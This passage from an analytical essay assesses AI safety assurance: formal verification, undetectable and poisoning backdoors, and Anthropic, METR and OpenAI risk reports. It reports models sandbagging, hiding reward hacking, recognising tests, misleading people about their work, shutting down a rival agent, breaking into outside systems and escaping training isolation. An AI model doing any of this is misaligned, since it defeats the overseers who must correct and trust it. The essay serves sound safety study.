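- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI can be as opaque as any current model, because its proposals take effect only if the verifier approves them. In the gate example, the world model is a description of the storage system, the specification is that a copy remains, and the verifier is the program that checks the proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. People would have to trust that code, but not the AI that found the proof.

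"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for each part by how much safety it would provide. A world model could be a black-box simulator learned from data, a model fully audited by human experts or, most ambitiously, one proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0, no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Automated red teaming is at level 4, so most of the tests developers run on today's models are at that level or below.

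Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for having a theory but a weaker one for having proofs, because bridge engineers mostly use their theory to estimate loads and then add a safety margin.

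A guarantee of this type is only as good as its world model. Suppose the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, and somebody has proved that the AI is safe for *n* steps according to the model. The chance that the AI is safe in the real world is then at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If each of the research assistant's 100,000 tasks counts as a step and *ε* is one in a million, this comes to only about 90.5%. To keep the risk from errors in the model to 0.3%, the developer would need an *ε* of about 3 in 100 million. The developer would need evidence for that figure, and ordinary testing could not provide enough.

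### What people have proved so far

The clearest successes are in ordinary software. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the core of an operating system), and a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, that showed formal methods could eliminate exploitable bugs. Such work has taken a great deal of skilled labour.

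Proofs about neural networks have mostly concerned very small ones. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of a prototype system that helps drones avoid collisions. The system used 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Every network took in five numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and scored five possible manoeuvres. One property was that if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a sharp right turn. The proof covers every combination of inputs that fits this description. It does not prove that the drone will never hit anything, because that also depends on its sensors, its engines and the other pilot.

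These networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, but they are tiny compared with a language model, which has billions of adjustable weights. The property was also easy to write down, whereas nobody knows how to write "does not scheme" as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs.

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to verify. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a tool that works out which algorithm a trained network has learned and writes it as a Python program. His team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that one such program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the program, so a developer would have to use the program instead of the network to benefit from it.

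Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to do something much more general. One part of its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led, was supposed to develop a general-purpose way of putting guaranteed safe AI into practice. ARIA (2025) announced that it had abandoned selecting a team for this part, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists as cancelled. The programme has widened its work on tools to include verifying software and hardware, and it plans to apply the tools to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work quickly.

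ARIA explains the change as a response to rapid progress in AI. Nobody had tried the general approach before the cancellation, so the cancellation doesn't show that it would have failed. It does mean that the best-developed work in 2026 is still in software, where proofs already had a good record. Proposals for wider use are at an earlier stage. For example, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models that people can formally analyse. It cites partial results that suggest this is feasible, but it is a research agenda rather than a working system.

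### Rice's theorem

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem (1953) as a reason why nobody can ever verify an advanced AI. The theorem is about what programs do, such as whether a program ever deletes a protected file. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly tell whether any given program has it.

To see why, suppose we had a perfect checker that could always determine whether a program will delete the protected file. For any program *P* that can't touch files itself, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes the file if *P* finishes. We could then find out whether *P* ever finishes by applying the checker to the new program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

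The theorem rules out only a universal tool that always returns a correct verdict on any AI agent. People can still prove things about a particular program, especially one that engineers designed to be easy to verify, like the gate. A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know". If a developer blocks everything that comes without a proof, it will block some harmless actions, but it won't approve a harmful one by mistake. Guaranteed safe AI relies on this.

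### The cost of checking a network

Rice's theorem does not apply to a network that does a fixed amount of calculation for each answer, because such a calculation always finishes. But checking the network might take a very long time. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method for solving NP-complete problems that stays fast in every case as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

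These networks use neurons that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues could verify the drone networks only because their method avoids examining most of these combinations.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. A particular network may be much easier to check than the worst one of its size, and a developer could train a network to be easier to check. But Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that nobody can reason formally about the weights of large language models. Ammann largely accepts this, but replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require formal reasoning about the weights. The proof would be about the world model and the proposed action, and the large network would only supply the proposal.

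### Flaws that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that someone who trains a model for a client can hide a flaw in it that the client has no practical way of finding.

The first uses digital signatures, codes that anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest trainer can add a hidden check to any model. If an input contains a valid signature, disguised as tiny variations in the data, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Testers who can only give the model inputs and look at its answers would have to forge a signature to trigger the flaw.

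The second result is stronger but applies only to certain training methods that rely on random numbers. The trainer can plant a flaw just by tampering with those numbers, and a client can't detect it even with all the weights and training data.

Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. If that is true, a test is practically no more likely to flag a model with such a flaw than a model without one. In the earlier calculation for hidden goals, the detection rate would then equal the false alarm rate, so a clean result would leave a 10% prior at 10%. A verifier that approved clean models and rejected flawed ones would itself be a test for the flaw, so it would face the same limit.

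Goldwasser and colleagues do not show that flaws of this type arise by accident, or that every planted flaw is so well hidden. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who can only corrupt the labels in the training data. Such an attack works only if training learns the rule for the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could then run the same training and learn the rule too. So the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

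Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defence both succeeded as the number of examples grew when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when it was a cryptographically hard pattern. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, and may have none if the attacker uses it rarely. The result does not cover attackers who can change the weights or the training software directly. An AI company should closely control who has that access, including any AI agents that help to train their successors.

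### The cost of agreeing on values

A proof needs a specification, and people may disagree about what should be in it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication it takes to settle such disagreements. The work first appeared in 2025 as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. In the model, *N* agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about *M* objectives until their estimates of each objective are within *ε* of each other, with high probability. In the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange grows at least as fast as

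*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*).

Ignoring a constant factor, five agents who want to agree on ten values to within 1% need about 1,700 bits. Fifty agents with a thousand values need about 17 million bits, or 10,000 times as many. That is only about two megabytes, so this bound alone is not much of an obstacle.

Another of Nayebi's bounds is more worrying. For a broad class of methods of reaching agreement, the number of messages agents must exchange in the worst case also grows in proportion to the number of situations they have to consider (*D*) multiplied by how far apart their initial beliefs are. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, *D* is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is more messages than any group could exchange, even about one value.

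These results cover the worst case, so real disagreements may be much easier to settle. But the model also assumes that everybody is rational and honest and that messages always arrive, which makes agreement easier. Nayebi also gives procedures that do reach agreement, so the results show that alignment can take a lot of resources, not that it is impossible. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a more informal account, Nayebi says that lower bounds are useful because nobody really knows how hard alignment is.

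The practical advice is to agree on a short list of values instead of trying to encode all of them. Nayebi also argues that some reward hacking is inevitable when there are very many situations and a limited number of samples, because the samples will miss rare, high-loss situations. Overseers should therefore concentrate on the situations where a mistake would be most dangerous.

### The gap between specification and intention

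The developer wants the gate to prevent anyone from losing data, but the specification covers only deletion. An assistant could overwrite the last copy of a file with zeros, or encrypt it and lose the key, and the proof would still be correct. The developer can add both cases to the specification, but somebody has to think of them first, as in a hazard analysis.

A specification such as "never cause harm" would cover all of these cases, but nobody can yet state it precisely enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it *believes* is harmful would avoid some of these problems, but would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

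The developer could choose something measurable that usually goes along with harm, but that would encourage reward hacking. It could also have a system learn the specification from examples of human choices, but even unlimited examples may fit several different sets of preferences.

Ammann replies that a specification doesn't need to capture everything people want. For an electricity grid, it could list the states the grid must never enter and treat performance separately. AI systems could help by looking for surprising cases that a draft specification permits. And because the specification is written down, outsiders can examine it and object, which they can't easily do with values a model has learned in training.

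This is a reasonable answer for grids and file storage. It helps less with research, which is the research assistant's main product. A subtly wrong paper about a drug's safety could do serious harm without any computer entering a forbidden state.

### Where verified software still goes wrong

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about files or networks. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools. The study found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

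Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, on randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs over three years, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point. One was CompCert, which its developers had mostly formally verified. Its errors were in parts the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed these errors, testing that used about six years of processor time found no wrong code in the latest version. No other compiler in the study did as well.

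So the proofs worked very well within their limits, and the bugs were just outside them. For the gate, the developer should focus its testing on the connection to the storage system, the list of backups, and any other route to the disk. This may not be enough if somebody attacks the machine itself. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

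### The gap between the model and the world

Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that a proof is about symbols, while people want guarantees about the world. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the code fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

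Dickson thinks the gap is far wider for the AI threats people worry about most. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that a machine for making DNA will not produce anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need accurate data about the body's initial state, which nobody can collect.

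Ammann answers that the model does not have to be precise, as long as everything it implies is true. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a useful guarantee without predicting the exact temperature. For viruses, it might be enough to block every sequence whose proteins might help the virus get into a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

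Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biologists can do even this, because they don't know what much of human genetic material does. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that such approximations are both feasible and useful. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, describes a simpler version in the same discussion. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine follows the list, but the proof wouldn't cover whether the listed sequences are safe, which the board would still have to judge.

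Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't check. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, along with hardware that reveals tampering. People would then have to trust the hardware instead, and someone would still have to inspect it.

Dickson seems to overstate the claims of the approach's supporters when he describes them as mostly expecting proofs that failure rates are zero. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also allows upper limits on the probability of failure, and Ammann says that the approach does not promise complete safety. Supporters also plan for the possibility that the model is wrong. A monitor would compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system if they diverged. The verifier might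 then only have to show that, over the next couple of steps, the advanced AI won't put the system in a state from which the backup can't recover. This is much easier than proving that a system is safe forever, but it doesn't help if a single step can do irreversible harm, as a deletion can.

They disagree more deeply about whether AI progress will close the gap in time. Dickson accepts that AI is getting better at finding proofs, but he thinks the hard part is building the models and specifications, and he expects AI to help little with that until it is already superhuman. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find errors in them much sooner, while people check the results. Progress in AI mathematics only partly supports Ammann's view, because world models, unlike proofs, are not easy to check automatically.

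Perhaps the most telling complaint comes from Hatfield-Dodds, who says that supporters of guaranteed safe AI talk about closed, well-understood settings when arguing that it is feasible, but about general AI systems when arguing that it is important. Ammann does acknowledge that it suits electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Securing such infrastructure would still limit the damage a misaligned AI could do, but it would not show that the AI is aligned.

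### What the invented developer could prove

Engineers could realistically verify the parts of the plan that are small programs with precise rules, but not the claims about the assistant's motives or about people.

| Claim in the plan | Could engineers prove it? | What would still need evidence, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| The gate never removes the last copy of a file | Yes | The list of copies is accurate, and there is no other route to the disk |
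| The network software passes messages only to approved machines | Yes | Staff have configured it correctly, and the approved machines are themselves secure |
| An alarm always makes the software cut the assistant off | Yes | The monitor raises the alarm in the first place |
| The monitor misses at most 5% of harmful misreadings | No | Nobody can define a harmful misreading formally |
| The assistant has no hidden goal | No | Nobody can define one formally, and the network is too large |
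| Staff respond too late to at most 2.5% of alarms | No | This depends on what people do |
| *u* is at most 0.3% | No | No specification covers failures that nobody has described |

The first three could still lower the risk considerably. In the safety case, *m* is just under 0.3%. Suppose that 60% of that risk comes from misreadings that would destroy files, and that there is a 1% chance that one of the gate's assumptions fails when it matters. Then

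*m* ≈ 0.3% × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 0.12%,

and the upper limit on the total falls from just under 1% to about 0.82%. The 60% would have to come from hazard analysis, and the 1% from testing and inspecting the storage system. The gate might lower *s* and *u* as well, since it blocks a deletion whatever the reason for it. It would do nothing about a catastrophe that began with a falsified research result, because no file would have to disappear.

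## What have developers shown so far, and what did reviewers find?

Nobody can prove most of the claims in the invented plan, so those claims need evidence, as do the claims real developers make. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several risk reports, in which it argues from tests, monitoring and experience that its models pose little risk. METR has reviewed several of these reports. OpenAI has described the arguments it wants its staff to make before training continues, and has held back one of its models.

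### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards and arguments as its models become more capable. In 2025 the policy committed the company to writing an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed a certain threshold. The case would identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. No model had crossed the threshold yet, so Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as a practice run on Claude Opus 4. They knew of no other developer that had prepared such a document. They called it a risk report because it describes the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk is below a preset limit.

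Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. "Sabotage" here means misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic excluded deliberate misuse by people and lesser faults such as flattering users or writing code that only passes the tests. The risk of sabotage would mostly correspond to *s*, the risk from scheming, in the invented plan.

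Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially if it has to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic didn't think these claims were enough by themselves, so it also examined nine pathways to catastrophe.

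| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging | Quietly underperform across a company's safety research |
| 2. Targeted sabotage | Undermine particular pieces of safety research |
| 3. Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses that a future misaligned model could use |
| 4. Data poisoning | Corrupt the training data of future models |
| 5. Leaks | Harm its developer by releasing confidential information |
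| 6. Self-exfiltration | Copy itself out of the company and operate independently |
| 7. Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without permission |
| 8. Sabotage at other AI developers | Undermine research at another company with large resources |
| 9. Sabotage in governments | Distort the decisions of a major government |

For each pathway, Anthropic asked how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its goals, the company's ability to notice and respond, and anything specific to that pathway. The first three correspond roughly to the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments in Clymer and colleagues' framework. Anthropic did not expect any one source of reassurance to cover all nine pathways. It had better evidence against plans that need long, careful work than against single harmful acts. Leaks were the hardest pathway to rule out, but the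 furthest from direct catastrophe.

The most direct evidence came from tests of secret sabotage. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task without being caught while it works on a harmless main task. Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task in its written reasoning. Another test measured whether the model could sabotage work rarely enough to escape spot checks. Opus 4 did extremely badly in the conditions most like real use, but was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored work were obviously different. Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might have done better on these tests with better prompting.

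It gave no probability for the overall risk because its staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on one. It also said the risk could rise substantially if any one of the main supports for its assessment weakened: the model's limited abilities, its lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, or the company's monitoring and security.

### What the reviewers disputed

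Anthropic asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR to review the pilot. According to Bowman and colleagues, both reviewers agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, down from 17 and six in a previous version. None was serious enough to change METR's conclusion.

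METR's main objection was that a model might not need to reason in words to hide a misaligned goal. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 would struggle to plan a deception without revealing it in its written reasoning. METR accepted this for complex plans, but thought leaving out incriminating thoughts could become a habit during training. METR also thought evaluation awareness might have affected the alignment tests more than Anthropic claimed, because recognising a test could become a habit in the same way.

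The third significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it worked out the difficulty of two pathways, sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data. METR pointed out that the difficulty depends on a company's precautions, and that an existing model could conceivably do either if there were none.

Some of the minor issues could also matter more for later models. Anthropic cited auditing games as evidence that its audits worked, but METR thought the planted flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. Finding them is weak evidence that auditors would notice a rare or subtle flaw. METR also worried that when Anthropic trained against the reward hacking it caught, it had taught Opus 4 to conceal the behavior. Anthropic replied that mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as hacks in its code. METR was not convinced, because nobody knows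 how the two rates should change in a model that is learning to hide its hacking.

The review also found an error. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, then revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only the published text could not have found this error. METR's access was still limited. It was able to interview only one employee and could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model.

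METR agreed with the conclusion partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. It thought the model could reliably do hour-long programming tasks with very expensive supporting software, but that serious sabotage would require far more ability. That argument gets weaker with each new model. Anthropic expected that models might relatively soon be able to subvert many of the tests and safeguards it had used.

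### Two reviews of Opus 4.6

Anthropic reached nearly the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible", although its staff now used the model heavily for programming and generating data. METR agreed with the verdict but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment tests, which the invented developer would call their detection rate. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR could reasonably use this evidence, but no developer can have it before a release.

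A few weeks without known incidents can also be misleading. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real outside system in January, before METR wrote its review. This happened during a test, so METR was still right about public use, but neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it when they assessed the model.

In May 2026, METR published a harsher review of a different argument. Anthropic had claimed in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and earlier METR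 research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR also criticised the logic, because a survey about full automation could miss the problem. AI might greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it, and this could contribute to the same danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, although Anthropic's argument had largely failed and METR relied on a different one. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the necessary research in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model automating any of them. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence, and it still found Anthropic's support for the conclusion inadequate in its updated review.

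### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, relied less on the model's limitations. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview seemed to be the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, but it was also much more capable and worked more independently. It had the opportunity to take most of the actions in the pathways, so Anthropic could not rule out any pathway based only on limits to the model's access.

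Anthropic's argument combines an estimate of how likely the model was to attempt something harmful with an estimate of how likely the attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but both estimates rely on the same tests of whether the model can act covertly. If the tests underestimated this ability, Anthropic would be too optimistic about both the model's intentions and its chances of getting caught.

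The update covers six pathways instead of nine. Anthropic left out those that depend on outside use because it had released the model to only a small group of customers.

It also classified misalignment by where it might come from. Some kinds should leave signs in the later stages of training, for example if the developer accidentally rewards cheating and the model goes on to cheat elsewhere. Others might leave none:

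- The model could pick up a bad habit from the text it first learned from, and later training could fail to remove it.
- It could learn the wrong lesson from many examples that each look harmless.
- It could already be misaligned and produce good-looking behaviour on purpose.

Unlike a list of pathways, a classification of misalignment by source can cover failures that nobody has described individually. Anthropic considered the first two sources less dangerous because it had no reason to expect them to produce consistent, strategic or secretive behaviour, at least at current levels of capability. The incidents that summer make this only partly reassuring. They were far from catastrophic, but Anthropic attributed its own to recklessness, and a reckless model can do damage without a consistent hidden goal.

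Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that this level of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. Before training, staff had checked the practice tasks for ways to earn rewards by cheating. They fixed many problems but missed others, and Anthropic had not measured how well the check worked. Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic corrected it to say that its red team had attacked one key component of the training monitor, not the whole system.

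### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) examines Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports. Some of the reasons came from controlled tests. For example, Mythos 5 shut down a rival when several agents had to compete in the same workspace. It also misled people about the quality of its work.

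Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's checks on purpose without leaving evidence. The other seven divide up the risk:

| Source of risk | Before safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe |
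| Unknown, severe misalignment in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Pathways that Anthropic did not list | Its search for threats is sufficient | No separate claim |
| Misalignment that somebody planted | Risk is low | No separate claim |

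Anthropic gives the clearest treatment of unknown failures in any of the reports. It argues separately about undiscovered flaws in a model and routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed. The argument about unlisted routes is weak, because it amounts to saying that staff thought carefully and found no others, which the invented developer can also say about *u*.

The claim that severe, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and the alignment tests. Anthropic says that each one makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent, unlike the studies in the earlier example, which all rested on one theory. The training review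 doesn't depend much on the model's honesty, but the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models do, so those two could fail together if the model is good at hiding misalignment.

Anthropic lists this problem among the report's limitations, along with the possibilities that abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari adds in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that models may understand the company's monitoring better than its researchers think. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which could help catch mistakes, but Claude is not an independent reviewer of whether Claude is safe.

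The report also had an important gap. When Anthropic published it in August, the company had not yet examined the transcripts of the July UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project. By then, Anthropic had also become less confident in one of its four lines of evidence, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

METR reviewed two sections of the report with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. For its November review of the section on automated research, which raised the doubt about Anthropic's early warning threshold, METR also received extensive non-public data. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi says METR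 questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk is low.

In an earlier post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found Anthropic's risk report moderately reassuring overall because the company disclosed alarming information that it did not have to share. As thezvi acknowledges, that inference depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst. It also gives a company credit for admitting mistakes, which is probably good for readers in the long run, because a company would have more reason to hide its mistakes if every admission counted heavily against it.

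### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Anthropic's reports mostly assess models that its staff or customers are already using. OpenAI's recent work puts more emphasis on the earlier decision of whether to continue training.

A failure during internal use was one reason for the change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI responded well. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

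After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. Under new monitoring rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

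In September, the company turned some of these practices into guidelines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

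Under the guidelines, developers should remove opportunities for reward hacking from the training tasks, hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. They should also track how often a model recognises tests and set levels at which this would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The last proposal addresses a weakness that METR had criticised in Anthropic's reports. Setting such a level in advance requires a developer to act when awareness reaches it, instead of mentioning awareness as a limitation and proceeding anyway.

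OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, and any one of them could stop the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This should make "paper safety" less tempting, but all the managers work for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need another argument that deployment is safe.

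OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection and how they fit together across research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. As the model gains access to more systems, alignment and controls on the wider system become more important.

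On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a new "Control Room" can halt all output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The total delay also depends on how quickly a monitor or a person detects the problem.

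Isolation and alignment could still fail together, because a misaligned model with strong hacking skills is the most likely to escape. OpenAI's red teaming can measure part of this dependence if it uses models at least as capable as the one in training.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November account, OpenAI says it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

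This decision is useful evidence about OpenAI's process, because an outsider learns very little from approval if every model gets it. Suppose 20% of the models that reach final review are unsafe. If reviewers approve everything, 20% of the approved models are unsafe. If they stop half of the unsafe models and none of the safe ones, about 11% are. An outsider who has never seen the reviewers refuse a model has trouble telling these two processes apart.

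Anthropic's pilot could not have provided such evidence. The company said that no decision under its policy depended on the pilot, since Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic did restrict the release of Mythos Preview, but because of the model's hacking skills, not because of an unfavourable conclusion in the risk update.

One refusal doesn't show how many unsafe models OpenAI's tests would miss. GPT-6.1 Astra failed in a way the tests could detect, but a model that behaved well only during tests might have passed. Outsiders also can't tell how close the decision was. The next approval would be more informative if OpenAI published the pass mark beforehand and the model's score afterwards.

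### How the reports compare

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in each of these reviews, but the support it found for the verdict varied a great deal.

| Argument | Anthropic's verdict | METR's access | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Very low, not negligible | Unredacted report, written answers, one structured staff interview | Simple deception may need no written reasoning |
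| Opus 4.6 sabotage, February 2026 | Very low, not negligible | Unredacted report and other materials | The alignment tests may miss too much |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | Extra non-public materials | The evidence does not support the verdict |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Low | Private report and extensive non-public data | The models may have crossed a warning threshold |

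Anthropic gives these verdicts in words, so nobody can compare them directly with a numerical limit such as the invented developer's 1%. They also measure something different from *s*. In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic said it was focusing on sabotage that could greatly increase the chance of a later catastrophe caused by more powerful AI, for example by half or more.

Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 4% without successful sabotage and 6% with it. A model with a 1% chance of succeeding then adds 0.02 percentage points. If the chances are instead 20% and 30%, the same model adds 0.1 points, which is five times as much, yet both increases might count as "very low". Anthropic could reduce the confusion by giving ranges, even wide ones, for the chance of successful sabotage and for its effect.

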